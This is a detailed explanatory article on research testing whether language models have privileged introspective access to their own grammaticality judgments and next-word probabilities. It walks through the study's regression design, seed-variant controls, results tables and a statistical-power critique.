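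### Three possible outcomes

With these measures, the researchers could ask how the match between one model's answers and another model's probabilities changes with similarity. They distinguished three outcomes. Here is what each might look like, with invented correlations between model A's answers and the probabilities of five models:

| Whose probabilities? | Similarity to model A | Uninformative answers | Informative answers, no introspection | Introspection |
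|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated model | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| A model from the same family | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Its base or instruct version | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| A seed variant | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Model A itself | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.35 |

If a model's answers are uninformative, similarity between models makes no difference. This could happen if the model does not understand the question and answers at random. The experiment would then provide little evidence about privileged access.

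If model A's answers are informative but involve no introspection, they match a model's probabilities better the more similar that model is to A. In the table, the match rises by 0.02 for every 0.1 of similarity. Model A's answers match its own probabilities best, at 0.22, but one would predict exactly that value from the other four models. Knowledge that model A shares with similar models would be enough to produce it.

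In the last column, the match with the other models is the same, but the match with model A's own probabilities is 0.35. Similarity accounts for 0.22 of this, and the remaining 0.13 is the same-model effect. The seed variant matters most for this conclusion because it is almost as similar to model A as model A is to itself, yet its probabilities match the answers much less well than model A's do.

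Researchers could still disagree about what produced a same-model effect. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* attributes models' success at predicting themselves to privileged access to their own learned abstractions. On this reading, a same-model effect could be a sign of privileged access without showing that the model introspects in the more demanding sense of being explicitly aware of how it processes text.

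### The regression

Real correlations don't fall on a neat line, so Song, Mahowald and Hu used linear regression, a method that finds the equation that best fits a set of data. Their equation predicts the match for each combination of models from both measures of similarity:

r(ΔMeta_A, ΔDirect_B) = β₀ + β₁ × r(ΔDirect_A, ΔDirect_B) + β_category + error

The slope β₁ measures how much the match improves as the models' probabilities become more alike. β_category raises or lowers the prediction by a fixed amount for each category. Self is the baseline, so its β_category is zero, and the values for the other four categories show how far they lie above or below self after adjusting for similarity.

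In this set-up, introspection would make the coefficients of the other categories negative. In the last column of the table, the slope is 0.2 and model A's match with itself is 0.35, so β₀ must be 0.15 (0.15 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.35). For the seed variant, the equation without β_category gives 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.34, but the actual value is 0.21, so its coefficient is −0.13. The other three categories fall short by the same amount, so they have the same coefficient.

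In the column without introspection, β₀ is 0.02 and all four coefficients are zero. If model A's match with itself were only 0.17, β₀ would be −0.03 and each of the four coefficients would be 0.05. Model A's answers would then match its own probabilities less well than expected from its similarity to the other models, which is the opposite of a same-model effect. Some coefficients in the grammar results are positive and about this size.

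The equation needs both measures. Without the slope, a negative coefficient for unrelated models could mean only that they are less similar to model A. But including the slope can introduce error, because a model's similarity to itself is always 1 and the equation has to extend the line from less similar models to that point. Suppose the true slope in the example were 0.3 instead of 0.2. The coefficient for the unrelated model, at a similarity of 0.4, would be off by 0.06 (0.1 × 0.6). For the seed variant, the error would be only 0.005 (0.1 × 0.05).

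Seed variants therefore allow a comparison that hardly depends on the slope. Song, Mahowald and Hu also analysed the OLMo models separately, using a simpler equation that predicts the match only from whether the answers and the probabilities come from the same model. The baseline is now pairs of different models, so introspection would show up as a positive coefficient for self.

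## Do models have privileged access to their own grammaticality judgments?

Song, Mahowald and Hu found no evidence of privileged access in their grammar experiment. A model's answers matched its own probabilities about as well as they matched those of closely related models, and the match was weak in every case. The models answered most of the questions correctly, so misunderstanding the questions can't alone explain the result.

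### The sentence pairs

*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) supplied 670 of the 1,048 minimal pairs. It contains 1,000 pairs for each of 67 sentence patterns. Linguists wrote templates for the patterns, and software filled them with words from a vocabulary of more than 3,000. Some patterns are simple, such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" against "Rachelle had bought that chairs". Others depend on meaning, so "No boy knew fewer than six guys" is acceptable but "No boy knew at most six guys" isn't. To check the labels, Warstadt and colleagues had 20 native speakers judge each of five pairs from every pattern. The majority agreed with the label 96.4% of the time, and individual speakers 88.6% of the time.

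The other 378 pairs came from two studies of example sentences in *Linguistic Inquiry*, a leading journal of linguistic theory. Linguists often publish such examples based on informal judgments, so both studies tested whether ordinary speakers agree. Sprouse, Schütze and Almeida (2013), in *A comparison of informal and formal acceptability judgments using a random sample*, drew 150 contrasts at random from the volumes for 2001 to 2010 and collected judgments from 936 people, which agreed with about 95% of the published judgments. Mahowald, Graff and colleagues (2016), in *SNAP judgments*, tested 100 more contrasts from the same volumes. Speakers chose the linguist's preferred sentence more than 75% of the time for 81 of these contrasts, but chose the other sentence more often for six.

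A few labels on the journal pairs may therefore be wrong. This affects a model's accuracy score but hardly affects the test of access, which compares the model's answers with its probabilities rather than with the labels.

For that test, the researchers kept only the 294 pairs on which at least 5% of the 21 models, meaning two or more, disagreed with the rest. This makes every match between answers and probabilities look weaker, because it removes the pairs on which the two most reliably agree. Among the OLMo models, the average correlation between one model's answers and another's probabilities falls from 0.36 on all the pairs to 0.14 on the 294.

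### Eight ways of asking

The eight prompts differ in what they ask about and in whether they show one sentence or two:

| Subject of the question | Prompts that show both sentences | Prompts that show one sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" | None |
| Grammaticality | "Which sentence is grammatically correct?" | "Is the following sentence grammatical in English?" |
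| Acceptability | "Which sentence is more acceptable?" | "Is the following sentence acceptable in English?" |
| The model's own behaviour | "Which sentence are you more likely to produce?", and the same question with "as a large language model" added | "Would you produce the following sentence in English?" |

Sprouse and colleagues regard a speaker's "grammaticality judgment" as a judgment of acceptability. Asking models in several ways keeps the result from depending on one choice of word.

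If models had privileged access, it would probably show in their answers to the three questions about their own behaviour. But the main analysis averages over all eight questions, so an effect confined to these three would appear at three-eighths of its size.

### Accurate answers that disagree with the probabilities

All 21 models scored above chance under both methods. Yet the two methods often favoured different sentences in the same pair. To measure this, Song, Mahowald and Hu used Cohen's kappa (κ), which corrects for the agreement that two accurate methods would reach anyway:

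κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Kappa is 1 when two methods always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as unrelated methods with the same scores would. Suppose a model favours the grammatical sentence in 85% of pairs under each method. If the methods were unrelated, both would be right in 72.25% of pairs (0.85 × 0.85) and both wrong in 2.25% (0.15 × 0.15), so they would still agree in 74.5%.

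The actual kappa was around 0.25 across models and prompts. In the example, this means that the methods agree in about 81% of pairs, only a little above the 74.5% expected if they were unrelated. The weakness of the link is clearer in the errors. Direct measurement favours the wrong sentence in 15 of 100 pairs, and the prompted answer is also wrong in about five of those 15, compared with about two if the methods were unrelated.

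Low agreement between a model's answers and its own probabilities doesn't rule out privileged access, because the answers could agree even less with other models' probabilities.

### How size changes the better method

Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters were more accurate under direct measurement, and larger models were more accurate when prompted. The researchers fitted an equation that predicts a correct response from the method and the logarithm of the model's size. If size is in billions of parameters, the equation gives these accuracies:

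| Parameters | Direct measurement | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 84% | 76% |
| 7 billion | 85% | 83% |
| 70 billion | 85% | 89% |
| 405 billion | 86% | 93% |

Results from direct measurement barely improve with model size, while results from prompting improve a lot. Prompting overtakes direct measurement at about 14 billion parameters, so the division at 70 billion is rough. Song, Mahowald and Hu suggest that larger and newer models understand the questions better, which fits Hu and Frank's account of task demands.

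Pasternak found a similar pattern in newer models by testing emphasis. After the question "Who did Phil give a book to?", the answer "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" fits, but "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" does not. The study tested 17 instruct models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families (0.6 to 35 billion parameters) on 282 such pairs, with emphasis marked in eight ways. Small models did better under direct measurement, while several of the larger ones did better when a prompt showed them both sentences. With that prompt, the best model, Gemma 4 31B, chose correctly 95.3% of the time.

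Size may be only part of the explanation. Pasternak proposes that models seldom capitalise or bold a word unasked, which makes both sentences improbable and obscures the difference between them. Asking the model a question avoids this problem because it only has to read the emphasis. When Pasternak marked emphasis with random strings of symbols, which models are even less likely to write, accuracy fell more under direct measurement than under the two-sentence prompts.

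These results are also relevant to privileged access. If a model only reported which sentence it assigned a higher probability, its answers would repeat every error in those probabilities, so prompting could not score higher than measuring the probabilities directly. Where prompting does score higher, the answers must depend on something besides that comparison.

### A model's match with itself

Song, Mahowald and Hu first compared the five categories of model pairs on the 294 minimal pairs without adjusting for how similar the models' probabilities were. Seed variants, base/instruct pairs and members of the same family did not differ significantly from a model paired with itself. Only pairs of unrelated models differed significantly, and their average correlation was 0.03 lower. The correlations never exceeded 0.25, even within one model. At 0.25, a model's probabilities would account for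 about 6% of the variation in its answers.

Across all the combinations, a model's answers tended to match another model's probabilities better when the two models' probabilities were more alike (r = 0.32), so the models were not answering at random.

The main regression then adjusts for similarity. It has a starting value of 0.0322 and a slope of 0.1026. For a model and itself, similarity is 1 and there is no category adjustment, so the predicted match is:

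0.0322 + 0.1026 × 1 = 0.135

Now take two models from the same family whose probabilities correlate at 0.9 (an illustrative figure). The coefficient for this category is 0.0519, so the predicted match is:

0.0322 + 0.1026 × 0.9 + 0.0519 = 0.176

Model A's answers would thus match its relative's probabilities better than its own. Privileged access would require the reverse, which would give a negative coefficient. The coefficient for unrelated models was also positive, at 0.0504, and both coefficients were statistically significant. The coefficients for seed variants (0.0043) and base/instruct pairs (0.0203) were not significant.

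Before the adjustment, models' reports matched the probabilities of unrelated models slightly less well than their own, so the positive coefficient for unrelated models does not show that models are worse at reporting their own probabilities. The coefficient turns positive only because the equation predicts a much larger shortfall for models so unlike each other. The two results are consistent if the probabilities of unrelated models correlate at only about 0.2 on these difficult pairs. The equation then predicts a shortfall of about 0.08 (0.1026 × 0.8), while the actual shortfall was 0.03.

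The positive sign therefore depends heavily on the slope. With a slope of 0.04 instead of 0.10, the coefficient for unrelated models would be close to zero. The result for seed variants is not this sensitive to the slope.

Song, Mahowald and Hu write in the abstract of the final version that their study shows language models "cannot introspect". They are more careful in the body of the paper, where they report a lack of evidence for introspection, which is the most that coefficients like these can support.

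### The same test on other pairs and models

The researchers ran the regression again on all 1,048 minimal pairs, and again on the 294 pairs with only the models of 70 billion parameters or more. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result:

| | All models, 294 pairs | All models, 1,048 pairs | Large models, 294 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope for similarity | 0.103* | 0.200* | 0.029 |
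| Seed variant | 0.004 | −0.017 | None this large |
| Base/instruct | 0.020 | 0.026 | 0.012 |
| Same family | 0.052* | 0.040* | −0.021 |
| Other | 0.050* | 0.050* | −0.015 |

Restoring the easy pairs changed the results little. The coefficient for seed variants became negative, as expected if models had privileged access, but it was small and not significant.

On the full set, larger models' answers matched probabilities better in general, and the size of the model that supplied the probabilities made no significant difference. This would be expected if larger models understand the questions better or know more about English. Better access to their own probabilities would have improved the match with those probabilities in particular. On the 294 pairs, the pattern was slightly different, and large models' answers best matched the probabilities of other large models.

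The large models are worth examining separately because they gave the most accurate answers, and an ability to introspect might appear only at that scale. Two of their coefficients are negative, but neither is significant. The coefficient for base/instruct pairs, the most closely related models in this group, is slightly positive. If a model's answers drew on its own probabilities, this coefficient should also be negative, because the probabilities of its base or instruct version should predict those answers less well than its own.

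The change of sign for the other two categories is probably due to the flatter slope, which leaves a smaller predicted shortfall to add back. The estimates are also less certain because at most eight of the 21 models are this large. This check does not support the idea that introspection emerges with size, but it is a weaker test than the one on all the models.

The separate analysis of the eight OLMo models, which does not adjust for similarity, compares each model with itself (8 combinations) and with each of the others (56 combinations). On the 294 pairs, the average correlation was 0.134 for a model with itself and 0.145 for different models. The difference, which is the self effect, was −0.011 and not significant. On all 1,048 pairs, the self effect was 0.0007.

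More than half of the 56 combinations pair a 7-billion-parameter model with a 13-billion-parameter one. Models of different sizes are less alike than seed variants, which should lower the average match between different models and make a self effect easier to find. Even so, the OLMo models' answers matched their own probabilities no better than they matched one another's.

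## Do models have privileged access to their own next-word predictions?

Grammar may be hard for a model to report on, because the model has to connect a notion like "grammatical" with probabilities spread over two whole sentences. Song, Mahowald and Hu therefore ran a second experiment, asking the same 21 models which of two words better continues a text. Again they found no evidence of privileged access. The models' answers matched their own probabilities no better than similarity between models would predict, for both real and meaningless text.

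### Why word prediction should be easier

Language models are trained to predict each token from the ones before it (*Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*, 2022). In that study, people were consistently worse at predicting tokens in the same collection of web text than even small models such as GPT-Neo-1.3B, which has fewer parameters than any of the 21 models in the experiment. Those 21 models therefore almost certainly have good next-word predictions to report.

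The quantity to report, ΔDirect, is also simpler for word prediction than for grammar. For grammar, it adds up log probabilities over every token of two sentences. For word prediction, both candidates follow the same beginning, so ΔDirect compares only the two words. If a model gives "marriage" a probability of 0.3 after a certain beginning and "fielder" 0.000003, ΔDirect is ln(0.3/0.000003), or about 11.5.

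A model predicts the next token at every point in its input. When a question quotes the beginning of a sentence, the model predicts what might follow that beginning as it processes the question, and its answer could in principle draw on this prediction. Answering such a question also requires less than forecasting the model's own future answer, which *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) tests by having models name a word they will write.

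### Four sets of 1,000 items

Each item consists of a beginning and two candidate last words. The researchers built two sets from real text and two from meaningless text:

| Set | Original word | Alternative word | Beginning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | marriage | fielder | "Van Gogh surprised everyone by declaring his love to her and proposing" |
| News | base | untrained | "Some cosmetics additionally use olive oil as their" |
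| Nonsense | stark | crusader | "ani division good allay tolerant spite despite" |
| Random sequences | inadmissible | savours | "Onoclea click bachelorhood cannon fodder Gavialidae polished fatalism baryta" |

The Wikipedia sentences come from articles that the site's editors list as especially important, so the models had very likely seen them in training. The news sentences date from 26 to 30 October 2024, which should be too late for any of the models' training data. (Alibaba and Mistral don't publish the date at which their data ends, but Alibaba had released Qwen 2.5 by then and Mistral released its model only weeks later.)

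To make the nonsense set, the researchers replaced every word in the news sentences with another of the same part of speech. The results keep only a rough sentence structure because the method could not handle word endings well. The random sequences are strings of 8 to 25 words picked at random from a word list, so they have neither structure nor meaning.

All the original last words are among the 8,000 most common in a list based on large collections of British and American English. For each one, the researchers picked an alternative with the same frequency, or the closest they could find. Otherwise, a model could often favour the right word just because it was more common.

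They matched the frequency of lemmas, the dictionary forms that cover all of a word's endings. "Savour", "savours" and "savoured" count as one lemma, so two words can match even if one appears in a much rarer form. In the random sequences, the alternative words were significantly more common in the exact form used, with an average log frequency of 5.31 against 4.71 for the original words.

### Why some items have no right answer

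On real text, a model's answers can match its probabilities just because both track the right answer. The two preferences may also match in size, since both tend to be large when the alternative is absurd, as "fielder" is after the sentence about Van Gogh, and smaller when it is only a little odd. Other models will show much the same pattern.

After the random words ending in "baryta", neither "inadmissible" nor "savours" is correct. A model still has to give one of them a higher probability, and if its answers match these arbitrary preferences, the match can't be explained by both being correct. Models are also less likely to agree with each other about these items, so privileged access would be easier to see. The researchers kept only the disputed minimal pairs in the grammar experiment for the same reason.

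The researchers still had to control for similarity, because two models may both favor common word forms or the same parts of speech even on random words.

### Six prompts

The researchers put every item to the models in six ways:

| Question | What the researchers compare |
|---|---|
| "Which sentence is a better English sentence?", with both complete sentences | The probabilities of "1" and "2" |
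| "Which sentence are you more likely to produce", with both complete sentences | The probabilities of "1" and "2" |
| "Which word is a better continuation after" the beginning | The probabilities of "1" and "2" |
| "Which word are you more likely to produce after" the beginning | The probabilities of "1" and "2" |
| "What word is most likely to come next in the following sentence", with both words in brackets, then the beginning | The probabilities of the two words |
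| The beginning, then "What word is more likely to come next", with both words | The probabilities of the two words |

The last two prompts are almost the same as ones Hu and Levy had used for word comparison. They come close to repeating the prediction task, especially the one that ends with the unfinished sentence, which a model can simply continue.

A match produced in this way could look like a same-model effect without showing that the model had reported anything about itself, because the model would be making nearly the same prediction twice. If these two prompts affect the comparison at all, they should therefore make a positive result more likely. But as with grammar, averaging over all the prompts would dilute an advantage confined to one or two of them.

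### Which words the models chose

On the Wikipedia and news items, the models chose the original word nearly every time under both methods, so they were able to answer the questions. Smaller models did somewhat better under direct measurement, as they had on grammar, while larger models were close to perfect under both methods.

On the meaningless items, the prompted answers favoured neither word overall. In the nonsense set, the probabilities slightly favoured the original word, which Song, Mahowald and Hu attribute to its part of speech, since it fits the place where a news sentence ended. In the random sequences, the probabilities slightly favoured the alternative, probably because its form was more common. The prompted answers showed neither tendency clearly, which suggests that they did not reflect some of the information in the probabilities.

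However, answers can split evenly without being random. If a model's probabilities favoured the original word in 500 of 1,000 items and the model reported them perfectly, it would also choose the original word 500 times. To find out whether the answers contain any information about the probabilities, researchers have to compare the two item by item.

### How well answers matched probabilities

The researchers correlated each model's answers with every model's probabilities and fitted the same regression as for grammar, separately for each set. An asterisk marks a statistically significant coefficient:

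| | Wikipedia | News | Nonsense | Random sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average match of a model with itself | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Slope for similarity | 0.396* | 0.834* | 0.491* | 0.561* |
| Seed variant | 0.012 | 0.013 | 0.012 | 0.020 |
| Base/instruct | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.015 | 0.002 |
| Same family | 0.048* | 0.055* | 0.065* | 0.065* |
| Other | 0.048* | 0.070* | 0.079* | 0.089* |

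The first row is the regression's starting value plus the slope, as in the grammar experiment. For the random sequences, this is −0.385 + 0.561 = 0.176.

A model's own probabilities account for about 12% to 15% of the variation in its answers on real text (0.35² ≈ 0.12 and 0.39² ≈ 0.15), compared with about 3% on meaningless text. Much of the match on real text seems to depend on there being a right answer that both methods can find.

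This helps to interpret the grammar experiment, where a model's average match with itself fell from 0.38 on all the minimal pairs to 0.13 on the 294 disputed ones. That fall could have been a side effect of how the researchers selected the pairs, since they picked out those on which the models disagreed. In the word experiment they selected nothing according to the models' responses, yet the match fell by more than half when the text stopped making sense. (Part of the drop may have another cause. It is hard to say which of two strings is the better English sentence when neither is a sentence.)

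### Similarity without a same-model effect

The match rose with similarity in all four sets. It rose by about 0.04 on Wikipedia text and about 0.08 on news for every increase of 0.1 in the correlation between two models' probabilities. The effect was also clear on meaningless text, so even there the prompted answers contained some information about which word a model gives a higher probability, and more information about models similar to the one that answered.

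All 16 coefficients for the other categories are positive, whereas privileged access would make them negative. The coefficients for members of the same family and for unrelated models are significant, though they depend heavily on the slope, as in the grammar experiment.

The seed variants are a better test because their similarity is already close to 1. If two variants' probabilities correlated at 0.95 on the random sequences (an invented figure), the regression would predict a match of −0.385 + 0.561 × 0.95 + 0.020, or 0.168, between one model's answers and the other's probabilities. A model's match with itself is 0.176, so the gap would be only 0.008, compared with the 0.028 predicted from similarity alone.

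Song, Mahowald and Hu again analysed the eight OLMo models separately, without adjusting for similarity:

| | Wikipedia | News | Nonsense | Random sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average match between different OLMo models | 0.354 | 0.395 | 0.155 | 0.180 |
| Average match of an OLMo model with itself | 0.361 | 0.398 | 0.161 | 0.188 |
| Self effect | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

All four self effects are in the direction that privileged access would produce, but they are tiny and none is significant (p > 0.25 in each case). Similarity could easily account for them. Given the slopes from the main regression, effects of this size would arise if the probabilities of different OLMo models had an average correlation of about 0.98 (for Wikipedia) to 0.996 (for news) instead of 1. Some of the pairs compared consist of a 7-billion-parameter model and a 13-billion-parameter one, which probably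 differ by more than that.

### Larger models

The researchers also repeated the regression with only the models that have at least 70 billion parameters. These models matched themselves a little better than the full group did, with averages of 0.38 on Wikipedia, 0.43 on news, 0.20 on nonsense and 0.23 on random sequences, but they showed no same-model effect. The coefficient for base and instruct versions of one model, the most closely related models in this group, was positive in all four sets but never significant. The only negative coefficients were for models in the same family on the two meaningless sets (−0.002 and −0.025), and neither was significant.

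Song, Mahowald and Hu describe their result as robust among large models. That is true of the absence of a same-model effect, but the effect of similarity was significant only on Wikipedia text. With so few models, the other three datasets provide little evidence for or against a similarity effect.

The regressions on model size use all 21 models and are more informative. In every set, larger models' answers better matched the probabilities of models in general. Making the answering model ten times as large raises the predicted match by about 0.10 on the random sequences and about 0.05 on Wikipedia text. The gain did not depend significantly on the size of the model that supplied the probabilities, so a large model's answers were a better guide to a small model's probabilities than another small model's answers were. As with grammar, this is easier to explain if larger models better understand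 the question, or what language models tend to predict, than if they have better access to their own probabilities.

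## How much does the negative result prove?

The two experiments give good evidence that models don't accurately report their own probabilities when asked about language, but they could easily have missed a weak form of privileged access. Song, Mahowald and Hu acknowledge that theirs is a null result and that another setting, such as larger or closed models, might produce a positive one. Pasternak also stresses that their conclusion rests on null results. Mahowald has since described the study more narrowly. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, write that it shows that "some (smaller) models" fail to introspect about their linguistic knowledge. (The 21 models did include a Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion parameters, which is as large as the bigger of the two models that Lederman and Mahowald tested.)

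### How large an advantage to expect

A null result means little unless the experiment could have detected the effect. The estimate below follows from a simple assumption and does not come from Song, Mahowald and Hu.

Suppose model A's answers draw on A's own probabilities and have no other connection with model B's. Let r be the correlation between A's answers and A's probabilities, and let ρ be the correlation between the two models' probabilities. B's probabilities can then match A's answers only to the extent that they resemble A's probabilities, so the correlation between A's answers and B's probabilities is r × ρ. A's advantage in matching itself is the difference:

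r − rρ = r(1 − ρ)

On the 294 disputed minimal pairs, r never exceeded 0.25. If a close control has a similarity of 0.95 (an illustrative figure), the expected advantage is 0.25 × 0.05, or 0.0125. Here is how it changes with r and ρ:

| Match of A's answers with A's probabilities (r) | ρ = 0.80 | ρ = 0.95 | ρ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.135, the average on the disputed pairs | 0.027 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
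| 0.25, the highest on the disputed pairs | 0.050 | 0.0125 | 0.0025 |
| 0.90, an accurate self-report | 0.180 | 0.045 | 0.009 |

Chance variation can easily hide an advantage of 0.0125. With n minimal pairs, the difference between two such correlations has a standard error of roughly √(2(1 − ρ)/n), which is 0.018 for 294 pairs and a similarity of 0.95. Halving the distance between the control and model A halves the expected advantage but divides the standard error by only about 1.4. A closer control therefore rules out similarity as an explanation more convincingly but makes privileged access harder to detect.

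To have an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 0.0125 between one model and one control, a researcher would need about 5,000 disputed pairs. BLiMP contains 67,000 pairs, so there would be enough even if models disagreed on only a quarter of them. (The true requirement is probably higher, because pairs built from the same template are not independent.)

Song, Mahowald and Hu improved their chances of detecting an advantage by averaging over eight prompts and many pairs of models. Averaging reduces the noise but doesn't enlarge the advantage, and the reduction is limited because every prompt and model used the same sentences. It might help more to average a model's answers over the prompts before correlating them with its probabilities. Quirks of individual prompts would then partly cancel out, which would raise r.

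The separate analysis of the OLMo models could have missed an advantage of the size the formula predicts. On the disputed pairs, the self effect was −0.011, with a p-value above 0.25. This implies a standard error of at least 0.009, so only an effect of about 0.018 or more would have been significant. The OLMo models' average match with themselves was 0.134, so at a similarity of 0.95 the formula predicts an advantage of just 0.007. On word prediction, their self effects of 0.003 to 0.008 are about what the formula predicts if the models' probabilities have an average correlation between 0.96 and 0.99. Those effects are therefore as consistent with privileged access as with similarity alone.

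The low correlations are better evidence than the missing advantage. If models reported their preferences accurately, r would be close to 1, and even a control with a similarity of 0.95 would leave an advantage of about 0.045. But a model's probabilities explain at most about 6% of the variation in its answers on the disputed pairs, and about 15% on average across all 1,048 pairs. Even if privileged access produced all of this correlation, the answers would be a poor guide to the model's probabilities.

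### What the regression can detect

Under the same assumption, the main regression would show no same-model effect even if A's answers drew only on A's own probabilities. In that case, the answers' match with any model's probabilities is r × ρ. Plotted against similarity, these values form a straight line that starts at zero and reaches r when similarity is 1. A's match with itself lies exactly on this line, so similarity would fully account for it, and the regression would give every category a coefficient of zero.

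The regression would show a same-model effect only if a model's answers depended more on what is peculiar to its own probabilities than on what those probabilities share with other models'. This is a demanding requirement, because there is no reason to expect a model that consults its own probabilities to rely more on the parts that differ from other models'.

However, the grammar results also contradict the assumption that a model's answers draw only on its own probabilities. On the disputed pairs, a model's answers matched its own probabilities at 0.135 on average, and unrelated models' probabilities correlated at only about 0.2. If the assumption held, the formula would predict a match of about 0.03 (0.135 × 0.2) between a model's answers and an unrelated model's probabilities, but the actual match was about 0.10. Most of that match must come from something unrelated models have in common,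 such as knowledge of English grammar.

These figures also suggest a rough limit on how much access there could be. If shared knowledge contributes equally to every match, and a model's access to its own probabilities explains the whole drop of 0.03 between its match with itself and its match with an unrelated model, then access contributes about 0.04 (0.03 divided by 0.8) of the 0.135. At a similarity of 0.95, a model's advantage in matching itself would be 0.002, far too small to detect with the seed variants.

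The regression could also miss a real same-model effect because it assumes that the match rises with similarity in a straight line. Only a model paired with itself always has a similarity of exactly 1, and the match might level off before that point. Suppose the line predicts a match of 0.22 at a similarity of 1, but the true curve reaches only 0.20. A same-model effect of 0.02 would raise the model's match with itself to 0.22, as the line predicts, so the regression would show no effect.

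A curve that became steeper near 1 would cause the opposite error, because it would look like a same-model effect. Song, Mahowald and Hu found no such effect, so only the first error could undermine their conclusion. Seed variants are already so close to 1 that this error can only be small for them. In the other families, the closest available control is at best a base or instruct version of the same model, so the shape of the curve matters more.

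### Access to shared knowledge

One could accept all this and still say that the models have privileged access, if this means access to their own learned abstractions, as in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. On this view, similar models will have learned similar abstractions, so a researcher who controls for similarity may remove the effect she is looking for.

Suppose, for example, that model A has learned a general concept of subject–verb agreement, which affects both its probabilities and its answers. A variant of A trained from a different random seed will have learned almost the same concept. A's answers will then match the variant's probabilities as well as they match A's own, even though A used its own copy of the concept to answer.

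This is not privileged access as Song, Lederman and colleagues define it, because the variant could answer just as reliably with no more computation. It could still qualify under a definition that counts only outsiders without a near-copy of the model. Even then, the grammar results offer little support for privileged access, since unrelated models' probabilities matched the answers only 0.03 less well than the model's own.

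The claim could also become too weak to be interesting if it required only that a model use its internal states, since a model does that in every task, including judging whether a film review is positive. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) uses a similar example to argue that introspection in the strong sense requires a model to represent its internal states as its own, not just draw on them. A model that applies its concept of grammatical agreement to a sentence is thinking about the sentence and need not represent anything about itself.

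### Controls that are nearly copies

The OLMo seed variants are even more alike than their name suggests, because they share most of their training. According to *OLMo*, the Allen Institute for AI's code repository for these models, the institute first trained the 7-billion-parameter model on about 3.9 trillion tokens. It then continued training that model three separate times, each time on 50 billion tokens in a different order. A maintainer confirmed in *Stage clarifications*, a discussion Neelectric opened on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, that all three runs started from the same model.

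The variants were therefore trained separately on only a little over 1% of their training tokens. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the shared first stage covered 5 trillion tokens, and the separate runs covered 100 or 300 billion each. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the paper on the OLMo 2 models, reports that the first stage used 90% or more of the total training computation.

This makes the variants an excellent control for similarity but leaves very little advantage to measure. If their probabilities correlate at 0.99, the expected advantage is at most 0.0025, even with the highest match observed on the disputed pairs. We would therefore expect to find no gap between seed variants whether or not the models have privileged access.

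A better compromise would be models trained on the same data from different random initial parameters. They would be less alike, so privileged access would be easier to detect, and differences in training data could not explain the result. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel's seed variants come close, but they are probably too small to answer the questions well.

The OLMo variants are also all base models of moderate size. Introspection might appear only in much larger models, or only in models trained to answer questions, and no seed variants were available to test this. Among the large models, base and instruct versions differ enough to leave more room for an advantage, but the comparison included so few models that it could have missed anything except a large effect.

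### Questions that do not require self-knowledge

Most of the prompts in both experiments are questions about English, not about the model. A model that is good at English can answer them without consulting its own probabilities, just as a teacher can mark an essay without considering what she would have written. If a model answers this way, the experiment shows that it didn't use privileged access on these questions, but not that it couldn't use it on others.

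Singh and colleagues argue that a test can establish privileged access only if its answers can't be worked out from the input. They re-examined an experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B Instruct saw example sentences with labels computed from its own internal activations, then had to label new sentences. The experiment's designers had taken the model's good performance as evidence of introspection. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the model's initial representations of the words, before it had processed them in context. For labels based on the main direction of variation in the activations, these classifiers did as well as the model or better.

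They then used labels that still came from the model's activations but no longer tracked the meaning of the sentences. The model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the most common label, so its earlier success had probably come from the sentences themselves.

In that case, information in the input produced a false positive. In Song, Mahowald and Hu's experiments, it could produce a false negative, because a model that can answer from its knowledge of English doesn't need self-access. Asking about the model's own behaviour only partly solves this, because a model asked which sentence it is more likely to produce could name the one it judges to be better English. Singh and colleagues mention a philosophical account in which people similarly answer "Do I believe this?" by considering whether it is true.

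The best reply comes from the results on meaningless texts in the word experiment, where knowledge of English helps little. The model would gain most there from consulting its own prediction, yet its answers showed no significant self-advantage.

If only the two prompts about the model itself showed an advantage, averaging over all six would have shrunk it to a third of its size. The code and data are public, so other researchers could analyse those two prompts separately without running new experiments.

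### Answers without reasoning

The models could not write out any reasoning before answering, because the researchers read each answer from the probabilities of the next token. Many newer models write out their reasoning first, and this often changes their answers. Song, Mahowald and Hu note that researchers still disagree about how to ask models multiple-choice questions, but defend their own method on the grounds that they used many different prompts and that the models behaved as expected.

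Letting the model reason might not make the test better. A model that could write freely might draft a continuation of the text, see which word it had used, and report that word. The report might well be accurate, but anyone who read the draft could report the same word. On the grammar questions, a model might write down that "keys" is plural and apply the rule for agreement. Its answer would then be more likely to be correct, but no closer to the model's probabilities.

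*Me, Myself, and π* forbids written reasoning for the first of these reasons, yet it reports that models predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it (p = 0.021). This doesn't contradict the results on language, because the tasks were different and the other models were not near-copies. But it does suggest that the lack of written reasoning is not enough to explain why Song, Mahowald and Hu found no advantage.

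### Newer and closed models

The 21 models date from 2024 or earlier, and researchers studying newer ones have mostly addressed different questions. For example, Pasternak compared the accuracy of prompts and probabilities in 17 newer models but did not look for a same-model effect. Because all 17 are open, researchers could test for one by comparing each model's answers with every model's probabilities, which would give 289 combinations.

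Lederman and Mahowald altered the internal activations of Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B Instruct and asked the models whether they noticed anything. Both sometimes did. This may show access to a different kind of internal state, but it doesn't show whether either model can report which sentence it assigns a higher probability. As late as October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* cites the 2025 study as its evidence on models' judgments about language.

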